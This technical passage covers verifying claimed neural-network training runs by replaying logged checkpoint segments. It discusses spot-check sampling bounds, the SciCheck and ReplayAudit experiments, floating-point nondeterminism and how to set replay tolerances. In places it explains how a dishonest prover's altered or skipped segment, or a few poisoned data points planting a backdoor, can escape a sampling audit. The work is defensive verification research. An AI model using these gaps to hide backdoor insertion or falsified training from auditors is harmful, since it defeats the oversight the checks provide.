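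If a log has one checkpoint per epoch, each epoch is a single segment, so even Q = 1 means replaying the whole run. Large language models are often trained for about one epoch, and then "Q per epoch" means Q segments in total. The algorithm as printed in the 2021 paper checks each epoch when the next one begins, so it never checks the last epoch, which produces the submitted model. Adding a final check after the loop would fix this.

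### Random draws after the commitment

The main alternative is a random spot-check. The prover first commits to the whole log, and the verifier then draws n segments at random and replays them.

Suppose the prover never computed a fraction f of the segments, and that any such segment fails if the verifier replays it. The first draw lands on a computed segment with probability 1 − f. If it does, there is one fewer computed segment left to draw, so the next draw is slightly less likely to land on one. The probability that all n draws miss the gap is therefore at most

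(1 − f)^n

For a gap of 10%, 28 draws leave a 5.2% chance of missing it and 29 draws leave 4.7%. The verifier thus needs 29 draws to catch such a gap with 95% probability. Other cases follow in the same way:

| Share of segments never computed | Draws for a 95% chance of detection | Draws for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

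The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so twenty-nine draws are enough whether the log has 300 segments or 300,000. For a fixed segment length, the verifier therefore repeats a smaller share of the training in longer runs. With top-Q selection, the number of replays grows with the number of epochs. Random draws also expose fewer checkpoints, since top-Q requires all of them for the ranking.

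For short logs, the formula slightly overestimates the number of draws needed. If 5 of 100 segments are bad, it gives 45 draws for a 90% chance of detection, but an exact calculation shows that 37 are enough.

A verifier can decide independently whether to replay each segment, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest for SciCheck, so the number of checks varies from run to run instead of being fixed. Liu and Sharma make this decision for every update, after recording commitments to the states before and after it.

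### How random draws performed in SciCheck

SciCheck is the most direct test of this formula so far. Nguyen and colleagues combined a random spot-check with a statistical judge that checks for signs of misconduct without replaying anything.

To build the judge, the verifier trains its own reference model under the same blueprint, on 30% of the data that the scientist uses. At each step it records 15 or 16 summary numbers, such as the loss and the sizes of the gradient and the weight change. It then trains a small neural network to recognise honest sequences of these numbers. The judge also applies two simpler checks, one that measures how much of the gradient points in a consistent direction and one that tests for numbers copied from an earlier epoch. The scientist submits the same kinds of summary numbers for its own run, and the verifier passes them to the judge. For the spot-check, the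 verifier replays 10 segments of 50 steps each.

Nguyen and colleagues tested three kinds of network, each at about 100,000, 300,000 and 500,000 parameters. The first was a simple layered network that separates signal from background in particle-physics data. The second was a convolutional network, a common type for images, that distinguishes cats from dogs. The third was an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits.

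They simulated three kinds of misconduct, each affecting 10%, 30% or 50% of the run:

- Sign flipping: the scientist reverses a share of the gradient's entries at every step, which pushes those weights the wrong way.
- Label poisoning: the scientist corrupts a share of the training data, for instance by swapping the labels of cats and dogs.
- Fabrication: the scientist stops training early and invents the rest of the record.

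The main experiment had 1,620 training runs by honest and dishonest scientists, and control experiments added 1,080. Nguyen and colleagues report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines the share of rejected runs that were dishonest with the share of dishonest runs that the verifier rejected, and a perfect score is 1. Each comparison had 15 honest and 5 dishonest runs, so a verifier that rejected every run would score 0.40.

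| Network | F1 | Honest runs rejected | Accepted with 10% fabricated | Accepted with 30% fabricated | Accepted with 50% fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layered network | 0.966 | 0% | 38% | 2% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 0.906 | 4.4% | 47% | 4% | 0% |
| Autoencoder | 0.976 | 0% | 31% | 2% | 0% |

SciCheck caught every case of sign flipping and label poisoning, at all severities. These attacks were easy to catch because they affected the whole run, so the replay failed whichever segments the verifier drew.

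The fabricated runs are a better test of the sampling. With 10 draws, at most 35% of runs should pass by the formula if 10% of the record is invented, 3% if 30% is, and 0.1% if 50% is. The measured rates are close to these, except for the convolutional network with 10% invented, where 22 of 45 runs passed the spot-check (another check then caught one of them). In 21 of the 22, the draws had missed the invented part. The exact probability of a miss was 30%, so the chance of at least 21 misses in 45 runs was a little over 1%, which is unlucky but not alarming in a table with nine such entries.

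The remaining run shows a real gap in the formula. The verifier drew the segment in which training stopped, and the scientist had honestly computed the first 35 of its 50 steps. The reproduction error was therefore smaller than for a wholly invented segment, and it stayed within the tolerance, which was loose for this network.

The honest runs that were rejected also all involved the convolutional network. The spot-check rejected most of them, because the network's replays vary more and its tolerance is harder to set, and the judge rejected the rest.

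### Why training statistics cannot identify a fabricated run

In SciCheck, the spot-check alone did as well as the complete system for two of the networks and slightly better for the convolutional one, with an F1 of 0.922 against 0.906.

The judge can detect some kinds of misconduct. If the scientist flips a share s of the gradient's signs, the measure of consistent direction falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its value in an honest run, so flipping 10% leaves about 64% and flipping 30% leaves about 16%. The check caught all flips of 30% or more, but few of 10%. Without the spot-check, the judge reached F1 scores of only 0.43 to 0.61, even after Nguyen and colleagues had tuned its thresholds for each network.

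Nguyen and colleagues tested whether their neural network and two standard methods for finding outliers could detect fabricated runs. Given a random fabricated run and a random honest one, each method rated the fabricated run as more unusual at most 56% of the time, barely better than chance. For label poisoning, the neural network scored 98% on the layered network and 100% on the autoencoder.

This result covers only three detectors and one way of inventing a record, but there is good reason to expect it in general, because the scientist reports the statistics and, after training honestly for a while, knows what realistic ones look like. Someone could also submit statistics from a separate honest run, which would be flawless. Only a replay checks whether the numbers came from the claimed run. The judge may still be useful as a first screen when no checkpoints are available.

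All of this evidence comes from small models, and current language models are at least thousands of times larger. Nguyen and colleagues tested each type of network on only one dataset, and they did not test scientists who design their logs to pass replays. The sampling formula doesn't depend on the size of the model, but the assumption that a bad segment fails its replay might.

### Conditions for the formula

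The bound (1 − f)^n is simple enough that it's easy to quote it where it doesn't apply. It holds only under several conditions.

The prover must not know the draws until it has committed to the whole run. If the verifier reveals 10 draws epoch by epoch, the last one comes on average about 91% of the way through the run, which leaves 9% unguarded. The prover must also be unable to influence the draws. In the ReplayAudit design, the random numbers come from a public beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable numbers at fixed times, and the auditor uses the first one published after the provider has sealed its record. (The prototype that Xia and colleagues tested drew its random numbers locally.)

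The prover should also not get unlimited attempts. A log with a 10% gap passes 10 draws about 35% of the time. If the prover can quietly submit a new log after each rejection, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 72%. SciCheck's public record of rejected attempts makes this resubmission visible but doesn't prevent it.

The segments also have to join end to end, and the final checkpoint has to be the submitted model. Otherwise, f describes only the log, and a prover could submit a flawless log of one run with a model from another. SciCheck doesn't check either condition yet.

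Finally, the bound assumes that a bad segment always fails when the verifier replays it. If it fails only with probability d, the bound becomes (1 − fd)^n. For a gap of 10% and d = 0.5, a verifier using the 29 draws detects the gap 77% of the time instead of 95%.

### Using training signals to guide the draws

Top-Q selection finds concentrated breaks, and random draws find widespread ones. Xia and colleagues combined the two approaches in ReplayAudit. The provider records the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, and seals this record before the draws. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these two values are, then takes 80% of its draws at random from the most unusual 15% of steps and the other 20% from the remaining steps. The provider knows which steps the auditor is more likely to draw, but can't predict the actual draws.

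Xia and colleagues first tested the ranking on a language model with 7 billion parameters. They did three runs of 200 fine-tuning steps, each with a different random seed, and altered five steps in each run. When the alteration was a learning rate four times too high, the top 15% of the ranking contained three of the five altered steps in every run. When the alteration was a skipped update, it contained only one of the fifteen altered steps across all three runs. This fits the weakness of top-Q selection described above, because skipped updates don't stand out the way excessively large ones do.

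They then measured the time for a complete audit on 100 steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each kind of alteration, they chose the number of draws that gave at least a 90% chance of hitting an altered step.

| Altered steps | Uniform draws | Guided draws | Change in audit time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a raised learning rate | 37 | 12 | 49% less |
| 10 with a raised learning rate | 20 | 6 | 67% less |
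| 5 with a skipped update | 37 | 46 | 38% more |

These savings are a best case. Xia and colleagues calculated the number of draws using their knowledge of which steps they had altered, which a real auditor wouldn't have. A provider could also report smoother signals than it observed. The auditor recomputes the signals for the steps it replays, and caught a false report that way in one test, but it can't check the signals for the steps it skips.

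It therefore seems best to treat the random draws as the main check and set their number with the formula, as if there were no ranking. The verifier can then add the few segments with the largest movements. These extra segments make the joined log from the 2021 experiment easy to catch, without reducing the chance of finding a widespread gap. Splitting a fixed number of draws between the largest movements and the ordinary steps is riskier. With 10 draws, the ReplayAudit rule leaves only two for the ordinary steps, which would find a 10% gap outside the top group only about a fifth of the time.

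### Why one altered segment usually escapes

Both methods have trouble with a small change in a single segment. If one of a log's N segments is bad, a verifier who replays n segments chosen at random will find it with probability n/N. SciCheck's runs had between 83 and about 660 segments, so replaying 10 would have found the bad one 1.5% to 12% of the time. To find it with 95% probability, the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run.

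Replaying a segment checks only that segment, because each replay starts from the logged checkpoint. Suppose the prover altered the weights in segment 40 and trained honestly from there. Segment 41 starts from the altered weights and correctly leads to its own end point, so it passes, as does every later segment. The change may affect the finished model, but the verifier can detect it only by replaying segment 40.

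Ranking segments by the size of their weight changes helps if the change is large. When Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on undeclared extra data during a single segment, the weight changes showed a visible spike there. They concede that neither the ranking nor random selection would catch a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

How much a skipped segment matters depends on the claim being verified. A prover who skips one segment in a thousand has still done 99.9% of the work, so the loss is trivial for a claim about computation, but it can be decisive for a claim about what the model learned from. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a certain trigger activates, and that a verifier who checks only a sample of segments could miss them.

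The proposal for OPEN-1B is to have many independent auditors replay individual steps until together they have covered the whole run. This works only if somebody coordinates them, because if the auditors pick steps at random, about 37% of the steps will still be unchecked after as many audits as there are steps.

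## Why an honest replay does not match exactly

Even with a complete log and the right checkpoint, batches and settings, a replay can end at slightly different weights. Computers round the result of nearly every arithmetic operation, so the final result depends on the order of the operations.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Training programs mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format, FP32, keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2^24), but just above that only the even ones. Adding 16,777,216, 1 and 1 in FP32 therefore gives two different answers:

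(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

In the first line, the exact sum 16,777,217 lies halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule for ties rounds it down. The second 1 is lost in the same way. In the second line, the two ones first combine into a 2, which is large enough to change the total. Both calculations follow the rules of the format.

The small numbers in a neural network behave similarly. One FP32 rounding changes a result by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. BF16, a 16-bit format common in language-model training, keeps 8 significant binary digits, so one rounding can change a result by up to 0.4%. Each matrix multiplication adds up long lists of products, and each gradient adds up contributions from the whole batch, so a single training step contains a huge number of sums whose terms can be added in different orders.

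### What changes the order

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads and then combines their partial results. In some programs, each thread adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, using an instruction called an atomic addition. The order of addition then depends on which threads finish first, so running the same program twice on the same GPU can give different results. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large language model, names atomic additions as a frequent cause of such differences. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that software can also time several routines for the same operation and pick the fastest. Different routines add in different orders.

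Changing the number of GPUs also changes the order of addition, because each GPU computes a partial sum and the full sum is split at different points. How the library combines these partial sums depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. A verifier with one GPU will therefore usually add in a different order from a prover with 48, even if both use the same batches.

Results also differ between chips. *Verde* (2025), which introduced Gensyn's library of reproducible operations, reports that GPUs with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory divide the work differently. Donaghy and colleagues describe two problems that remain even when the order of operations is the same. Some chips compute a × b + c as one operation and round once, while others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple GPUs also treat numbers extremely close to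 zero as exactly zero, whereas Nvidia GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default. In low-precision matrix multiplication, GPUs from different makers also round intermediate results differently.

### From one rounding difference to a different model

Suppose that after one step, a single replayed weight differs from the logged one by 0.00000001. In the next step, this slightly changes the model's predictions, which changes the gradients of many other weights. Soon most of the replayed weights differ from the logged ones in their last digits.

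Whether the difference then grows depends on the shape of the loss. For a single weight, let h be the curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weight changes. If two copies of the weight are a distance d apart, their gradients differ by about hd, so one step with learning rate η changes the difference to

d_new = (1 − ηh) · d

With η = 0.1 and h = 2, the difference shrinks by 20% per step and soon becomes negligible. With h = −2, where the loss curves downwards, it grows by 20% per step and reaches about 0.8 after 100 steps. Too high a learning rate also makes the difference grow, even where the loss curves upwards. With h = 2 and η = 1.1, the factor is −1.2, so the copies swap sides and end up 20% farther apart at each step.

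A real network has millions of weights, and the curvature differs between directions and changes during training. Some differences shrink while others grow, and it is hard to predict which will dominate.

### The 2021 noise model

Jia and colleagues describe all this with one extra term in the update rule:

W_(t+1) = W_t − η∇L + z_t

Here z_t is the noise from the hardware and low-level software at step t. The noise is assumed to be independent from step to step and to always have the same distribution.

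Their theorem concerns entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If the noise could take four equally likely values, its entropy H(z) would be 2 bits. Once the current weights are known, the noise is the only uncertain part of the next update, so each step adds H(z) bits of uncertainty about the path, and T steps add T · H(z). The number of possible paths therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the example, ten steps add 20 bits, which corresponds to about a million possible paths.

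Replaying short segments keeps this uncertainty small. Jia and colleagues also conclude that nobody can reproduce a long run exactly, but this follows only if the noise is present at every step.

### Where the model falls short

The assumption of a fixed distribution is doubtful. Su and colleagues compared gradients from honest training on ten GPUs, using language, vision and image-generation models. The differences were typically larger early in training. This alone doesn't weaken the theorem much, because entropy would still accumulate, though at a changing rate.

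The theorem's independence assumption is a bigger problem. If two GPUs of different types each always add in their own fixed order, neither has any randomness, so H(z) is zero and the theorem predicts no uncertainty. Yet their results may differ at every step. If the verifier doesn't know which of eight such set-ups the prover used, that adds at most 3 bits of uncertainty for the whole run, not 3 bits per step. The theorem therefore fits the random order of atomic additions on one machine much better than the systematic differences between machines, which a verifier in an ownership dispute may well face.

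Entropy also measures how many paths are possible, not how far apart they are. Suppose each step halves any existing difference and adds a rounding error of at most ε. The number of paths still grows exponentially, but the difference never exceeds 2ε. Conversely, later steps can greatly magnify a tiny difference without adding entropy. The update rule allows this because the gradient depends on the current weights, but the theorem counts only the new noise at each step.

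Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) isolated this magnifying effect in *The Butterfly Effect*. They copied a partly trained network, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both on identical batches with all random variation removed. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the copies to different solutions. The effect faded quickly if they made the change later. Pre-trained networks (those that had already had a long first round of general training) were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialized ones, although more pre-training made some language models less stable.

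The distance between the copies did not grow exponentially over training, so the 20% growth per step in the example above can't continue for long. The results suggest that early segments are the hardest to reproduce and that fine-tuning is usually easier to replay than training from scratch. This evidence is only suggestive because the experiments mainly compared finished networks rather than networks a few hundred steps after the change. Changing a whole weight may also be a much larger disturbance than a rounding error.

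The theorem thus gives a reason to keep segments short, but it can't say how short, or how large an honest error will be.

### The 2021 reproduction experiment

Jia and colleagues measured the reproduction errors on their two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. After the full 200 epochs, they replayed the training with the same starting weights, batches and settings. For each checkpoint interval, they divided the largest error in the run by d_ref. The result is 0 for an exact match and 1 if the replay ended as far away as an independently trained model would.

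The table gives errors in the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each weight. In this norm, d_ref was 71.4 for ResNet-20 and 58.2 for ResNet-50.

| Replay | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One step at a time (k = 1) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| Whole run, deterministic operations | 0.569 | 0.816 |

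In the second row, the replay of ResNet-20 used the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order, but it still ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. A verifier that repeated the whole run and compared only the final weights could hardly distinguish an honest log from a false one.

By cosine similarity, the replayed ResNet-50 was much closer to the original than its ℓ2 error suggests. This measure compares the directions of two sets of weights, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. From the reported figures, the replayed ResNet-50 had a similarity of about 0.68 to the original, against 0.15 for independently trained models. For ResNet-20, the values were 0.24 and 0.17.

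These figures also allow a rough test of the noise model. If errors were independent, averaged zero and were neither magnified nor reduced by later steps, the total would grow with the square root of the number of steps, as in a random walk. Over 78,000 steps, a one-step error of 0.001 would grow about 280-fold, to 0.28. The measured error was more than three times that. For ResNet-50, the same calculation gives 0.56, and the measured error was 0.815. The test is imprecise because the one-step figures are rounded and their uncertainty is about as large as the values themselves. But the calculation used the largest one-step errors, which should have made the predictions too high, so later steps probably magnified the differences.

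**Deterministic operations.** The training library PyTorch has a mode that replaces some routines whose results vary between runs with repeatable ones. This mode reduced the whole-run error of ResNet-20 by about 40%, but made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. It made no difference for ResNet-50, and Jia and colleagues suggest that the mode did not control the main source of randomness in that network.

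The remaining errors in the 2021 experiment probably came from incomplete control of the training run, not from an unavoidable property of training, because fully deterministic training on one machine should give an error of exactly zero. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) achieved this for small medical models. Independent runs on the same hardware produced trained weights with identical hashes. The image tests also required turning off the automatic choice of routines, loading data in a single thread and fixing the seeds for augmentation.

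The replay error rises with k, the number of training steps between checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, saving one checkpoint per epoch (k = 390) still gave a smaller error than replaying the whole run with deterministic operations, and it did not slow training or reduce accuracy. Shorter segments are therefore a much better remedy for an ordinary training run than a deterministic mode that is only partly effective.

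**Learning rate.** With k = 12, the learning rate had little effect on the error when it was well below 1, but at 1 the error rose sharply. Jia and colleagues think training becomes unstable at this rate, so a tiny difference leads to distinct weights after a few steps. This would fit the formula above, where the difference grows once ηh exceeds 2.

The experiment covers only two image classifiers, so it doesn't establish that one checkpoint per epoch is enough for other models.

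### Making replays exact

The alternative to tolerating errors is to remove them. Counter-based random-number generators, which OPEN-1B uses, keep no running state. They make the random draws repeatable, but they don't control the order in which a GPU adds numbers. Jia and colleagues were therefore too optimistic in hoping that these generators could remove most or all of the noise.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an early approach based on rounding. The prover computes with more digits than it needs and then rounds the results, which removes most small differences between machines. But if one machine gets 0.4999999 and another gets 0.5000001, rounding to a whole number gives 0 and 1. So the prover logs which way it rounded in close cases, and the verifier rounds the same way.

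A more direct method is to rewrite the basic routines, or kernels, so that they always add in the same order. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% of matrix-multiplication speed for one such set of kernels. The developers of DeepSeek-V4 made their whole training system deterministic and, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, kept the overhead minimal. They did so partly because errors are easier to track down when a run can be repeated exactly. Large developers therefore have a reason to adopt repeatable training even if nobody asks them for a proof.

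However, determinism on one type of machine doesn't guarantee the same result on another. Donaghy and colleagues reserve the word "reproducibility" for getting the same result across different types of machine. To achieve this for OPEN-1B, they fixed the order of addition, but they also always rounded after the multiplication and again after the addition, and treated numbers extremely close to zero as zero on every machine. The last rule follows Apple's GPUs, since every machine has to behave like the most limited one. To replay a step on one device, the program works through the 48 GPUs' shares one at a time and adds their gradients in the order the cluster used.

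The slowdown was about fivefold on OPEN-1B's six servers and 6.8-fold on a single eight-GPU server. With BF16 arithmetic, the slowdown on one server would have been about twelvefold, so Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit integers in much of the network instead. After 400 billion tokens, the model's loss was about 0.2 higher than that of a BF16 comparison model. Hashing the full state added six seconds to each step, which reduced the speed on six servers by 22%.

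Rhyner and colleagues found a method that takes much less computation for MXFP4, a 4-bit format for training language models. In this format, each block of 32 numbers shares a scale that is a power of two, and each number is stored as a small value such as 0.5, 3 or 6. Every product in a sum is therefore a whole number times a common unit. If these whole numbers, ignoring their signs, add up to less than 16,777,216, no partial sum reaches the range where FP32 can't represent every whole number. The GPU's fast FP32 addition is then exact in any order.

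CertiSum checks this condition with quick upper bounds. In a test on educational web text, 99.2% of matrix-multiplication results needed no more than 24 binary digits. When a result fails the check, the program recomputes it with exact arithmetic. For attention and most weight gradients, it uses exact arithmetic from the start.

Rhyner and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion parameters for 200 steps on AMD GPUs and on Nvidia GPUs, and the weights and optimizer states matched bit for bit. With the manufacturers' ordinary 4-bit routines, the losses differed starting at the first step, typically by 0.75% on web text and at worst by 13%. In a second test, on AMD GPUs, they changed the number of GPUs and the division of work four times during a run, and this also did not change any bits of the result.

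For larger inputs, CertiSum took 12% to 60% more time per step than inexact 4-bit training, but was still at least as fast as ordinary BF16 training on the same AMD GPUs. This suggests that exact replay no longer has to make training several times slower. But the run was short, at 200 steps, the method currently works for only one number format, and a developer has to adopt it before training begins.

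### Comparing hashes of replayed weights

Once replays are exact, the verifier can compare hashes instead of measuring distances, as OPEN-1B's auditors do. *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) describes a blockchain design that relies on this comparison. Its miners train models for customers in stages of one or more epochs. For each stage, the miner publishes the starting weights and a hash of the final weights. The verifier replays the stage, hashes its own result and accepts only if the two hashes match.

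This lets the verifier check a stage without the miner's final weights, and leaves no tolerance within which a miner could hide a small deviation. A bad segment always fails its replay, so d = 1 in the sampling formula for random spot-checks. Cao and colleagues prove that, under this condition, honest training is the most profitable strategy even without fines, as long as it makes a profit at all and the verifier checks at least two stages.

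The hash also serves as a lottery ticket, as in Bitcoin. The miner combines it with the hash of the previous block, and if the hash of the combination is small enough, the miner may add the next block. Approximate agreement would be useless here, because even a small difference in the hashed data produces a completely different hash.

All of this depends on exact replay, which Cao and colleagues assume in a footnote. They write that miners could eliminate the noise by using the same software versions or by agreeing on the most significant bits of the results, but neither is enough. The same software can add numbers in different orders on different GPUs, and even on one GPU if it uses atomic additions.

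Keeping only the leading digits has the same rounding problem. Suppose two honest replays differ by 0.00000001 in each weight, and the miners round to four decimal places. Each weight then has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of rounding differently. In a model with a million weights, about 100 will round differently, and one is enough to change the hash.

A mismatch could cost an honest miner its security deposit, and miners with different GPUs could disagree about which blocks are valid. The paper's simulations can't reveal this problem because they used coin tosses instead of actual training. To work as described, SEDULity would need every miner to use either the same type of GPU with fully deterministic software or a library that gives identical results on all their machines.

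Neither option helps with a log from an ordinary training run, because nobody can make the original arithmetic reproducible afterwards. Su and colleagues also consider exact replay hard to deploy in optimized training systems, and think it adds more overhead than their own method, which accepts small differences between honest runs on different machines.

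## Setting the tolerance

Unless replays are exact, the verifier needs a rule for how much difference to accept. In the 2021 protocol, a segment passes if its reproduction error is no larger than the tolerance, δ. The verifier rejects the log if any segment it checks fails.

With exact replay, δ can be zero. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the matrix multiplications of several Nvidia GPU types exactly on a CPU, so exact replay may become possible for some ordinary training runs too. For most logs, though, someone has to choose a nonzero δ. If it is too small, honest provers fail, and if it is too large, the replay proves little.

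### The 2021 condition

Jia and colleagues require that

largest honest error < δ < d_ref

The left side lets honest logs pass. The right side prevents the verifier from treating two independently trained models as the same model. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, d_ref is 71.4 in the ℓ2 norm, and multiplying it by the relative errors from the reproduction experiment gives these ranges:

| Replay | Largest honest error | Permitted δ |
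|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | about 0.07 | 0.07 to 71.4 |
| Whole run | 68.2 | 68.2 to 71.4 |

For single steps, the largest tolerance δ the condition permits is about a thousand times the smallest, and it gives no basis for choosing among the values in between. For the whole run, the condition still permits a δ, but it would be nearly useless.

Setting δ just below d_ref makes the test very weak. The independently trained models had a cosine similarity of about 0.17. If their weight vectors have equal norms, a distance of 71.4 between them means each is about 55 from the zero vector. A verifier with δ = 70 would therefore accept a final checkpoint in which every weight is zero. The upper bound excludes only absurd choices of δ, so the useful values lie near the lower bound.

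In their companion article, Jia and colleagues report setting δ in practice two orders of magnitude below d_ref, which would be 0.71 here. That is ten times the largest single-step error, a comfortable margin. But drift grows with the segment length k while d_ref stays the same, so longer segments reduce the margin. Once the replay errors of honest logs exceed 0.71, the rule rejects those logs.

The 2021 paper also suggests setting δ to the average size of a few gradient updates. This is too loose for one-step segments, because if the prover skips a step, the reproduction error equals the size of the missing update, and any skipped update smaller than the average would pass. The rule is stricter for longer segments, where skipping a segment usually leaves a gap of many updates, but an honest prover's error may then also exceed one update.

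Neither rule removes the need for measurement. Jia and colleagues write that the verifier should calibrate δ before verification starts, because δ depends on the hardware, architecture, dataset, checkpoint interval and training settings.

### False rejection and false acceptance

A verifier can falsely reject an honest log because numerical drift exceeded δ, or falsely accept a segment that the prover did not compute as declared. Raising δ makes false rejections rarer and false acceptances more common.

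The difficulty of this trade-off depends on how far apart honest and dishonest errors are. If honest errors never exceed 0.1 and the smallest dishonest error that matters is 50, any δ between them works. If honest errors reach 5 and some dishonest ones are only 3, no δ separates them. The verifier then has to shorten the segments, control the hardware more tightly or measure the difference in another way.

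False rejections also compound, because an honest log has to pass every replay. If each honest segment fails with probability r, independently of the others, a check of n segments rejects the log with probability

1 − (1 − r)^n

| False rejections per segment | 10 segments | 29 segments | 200 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |

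The middle column is the number of random draws needed to find a 10% gap with 95% probability, and the last is the number of replays in a 200-epoch run with one segment per epoch. If 0.5% of honest segments fail the check, a verifier making 29 draws will reject about one honest prover in seven. To reject only 1% of honest provers with the same number of draws, the failure rate per segment has to be about 0.035%, or one in 2,900.

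Treating segment failures as independent is a simplification, because errors tend to be larger early in training and an unusual GPU affects every segment of a log. Suppose one prover in 200 has a machine that drifts too far on every segment, and all the others always pass. The failure rate per segment is still 0.5%, but the verifier rejects only 0.5% of honest logs instead of 14%. However, that same prover fails every time, even if the verifier draws different segments.

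### A fixed distance

The simplest tolerance is one distance for the whole run, as in the 2021 protocol. It is easy to state and check, but the weights move farther in some segments than in others. Suppose they move a distance of 5 in a segment early in training, and 0.5 in a segment near the end, after the prover has lowered the learning rate. With a tolerance of δ = 0.71, the verifier would notice if the prover had skipped the first segment but not if it had skipped the second.

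Top-Q selection partly hides this weakness because it replays the segments where the weights move most, which is where a fixed limit is most sensitive. Random selection also picks segments where the weights move little, so a verifier that switches to it from top-Q should probably change its tolerance too.

Whether a change exceeds the tolerance also depends on how distance is measured. In the ℓ2 norm, changing a single weight by 0.5 adds at most 0.5 to the error, which is below the limit of 0.71. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest difference in any one weight. Its d_ref for the same network is 2.68, so the limit, a hundredth of that, is 0.027, and the same change would be almost twenty times too large. But a small shift in all the weights at once may stay within the ℓ∞ limit and still be large in the ℓ2 norm.

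### An error relative to the segment's movement

SciCheck deals with quiet segments by dividing the distance by how far the replay moved:

relative error = (distance from replayed end to logged end) / (distance from start to replayed end)

If the replay moves the weights by 2 and ends 0.1 away from the logged weights, the relative error is 0.05. If the scientist skipped the segment and logged the same weights at both ends, the replay ends as far from the logged weights as it moved, and the error is exactly 1. So the tolerance δ has to be below 1, whatever the model or learning rate.

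The verifier finds δ by replaying segments of its own reference run and multiplying the largest error by 10. Nguyen and colleagues also set a minimum of 0.0001, because otherwise a verifier whose own replays were exact would get a tolerance of zero.

On the convolutional network, this procedure gave tolerances from 0.05 to 0.84, depending on the verifier's run and the size of the network. The largest honest errors in calibration thus ranged from 0.005 to 0.084. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the variation to GPU convolution routines whose results can differ each time they run.

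A δ of 0.84 still catches a wholly skipped segment, but it can pass a segment with many steps skipped. In the one partly computed segment that passed, the scientist had skipped the last 15 of 50 steps. The relative error was 0.58, below the δ of 0.65. The error was larger than the fraction of steps skipped, 0.30, because training steps do not all point the same way. If their directions were unrelated, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and the error would be √0.30 ≈ 0.55, close to the measured value.

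By the same estimate, omitting even one of 50 steps would produce an error of about 0.14 and fail at δ = 0.05. A tolerance of δ = 0.84 would allow about 35 of the 50 steps to be missing. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the upper end of SciCheck's range is too loose to support a claim about the amount of computation.

Even with a tenfold margin, the spot-check rejected about 3% of honest runs of the convolutional network. Nguyen and colleagues have good evidence that the calibration was at fault. In the main experiment, the spot-check rejected three honest runs at the middle network size. When they repeated the scientists' runs at that size twice, with the same random seeds but new reference runs for the verifiers, it rejected none either time. A verifier that calibrates on a single run can evidently set the tolerance too tight, even after multiplying it by 10.

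Relative errors can make ordinary rounding differences look large when the weights hardly move during a segment, because the denominator is small. A drift of 0.01 is 0.5% of a movement of 2, but 20% of a movement of 0.05. Drift usually shrinks as the learning rate falls, but not necessarily as fast as the movement does.

### Calculating the limit instead of measuring it

The rules of floating-point arithmetic give a worst-case bound on the rounding error of any operation. A verifier could use this bound as the tolerance and would never reject an honest result. But rounding errors in an honest result mostly cancel out and stay far below the worst case, so this tolerance is much looser than it needs to be.

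*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared calculated and measured limits for running finished models rather than training them. The measured limits were based on how much the result of each operation varied across four types of GPU. For Transformers, they were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the calculated ones. In tests where a dishonest provider tried to change the model's answer while staying within the limits, up to 2.4% of attempts succeeded against the calculated limits and none against the measured ones. The measured limits also caused no false rejections.

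A training segment chains a vast number of operations, so a worst-case bound for a whole segment would be even looser. Calculated bounds are more useful for settling a dispute about one operation. TAO first narrows a disagreement to a single operation, where a result outside the calculated bound is conclusive.

### OVIG's percentile profile

OVIG, which shares several authors with TAO, applies the idea of measured limits to outsourced fine-tuning. After the provider commits to its checkpoints, segments are drawn at random. Each member of an odd-sized committee replays them separately, and the majority decides. The provider is paid if all the drawn segments pass. Otherwise, it loses the payment and part or all of a deposit. The customer publishes the tolerance with the job, so the provider knows it before training.

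After replaying a segment, a committee member has two sets of weights for the end of that segment, its own and the provider's. It computes the gradient of the loss at both, using the same batch. For each weight, it then records the absolute difference between the two gradients and the relative difference, which is the absolute difference divided by the larger of the two gradients.

It computes 23 percentiles of the absolute differences, from the 1st to the 100th, and the same 23 for the relative differences. The 50th percentile is the median difference, for example, and the 100th is the largest. The segment passes only if all 46 values are within their limits.

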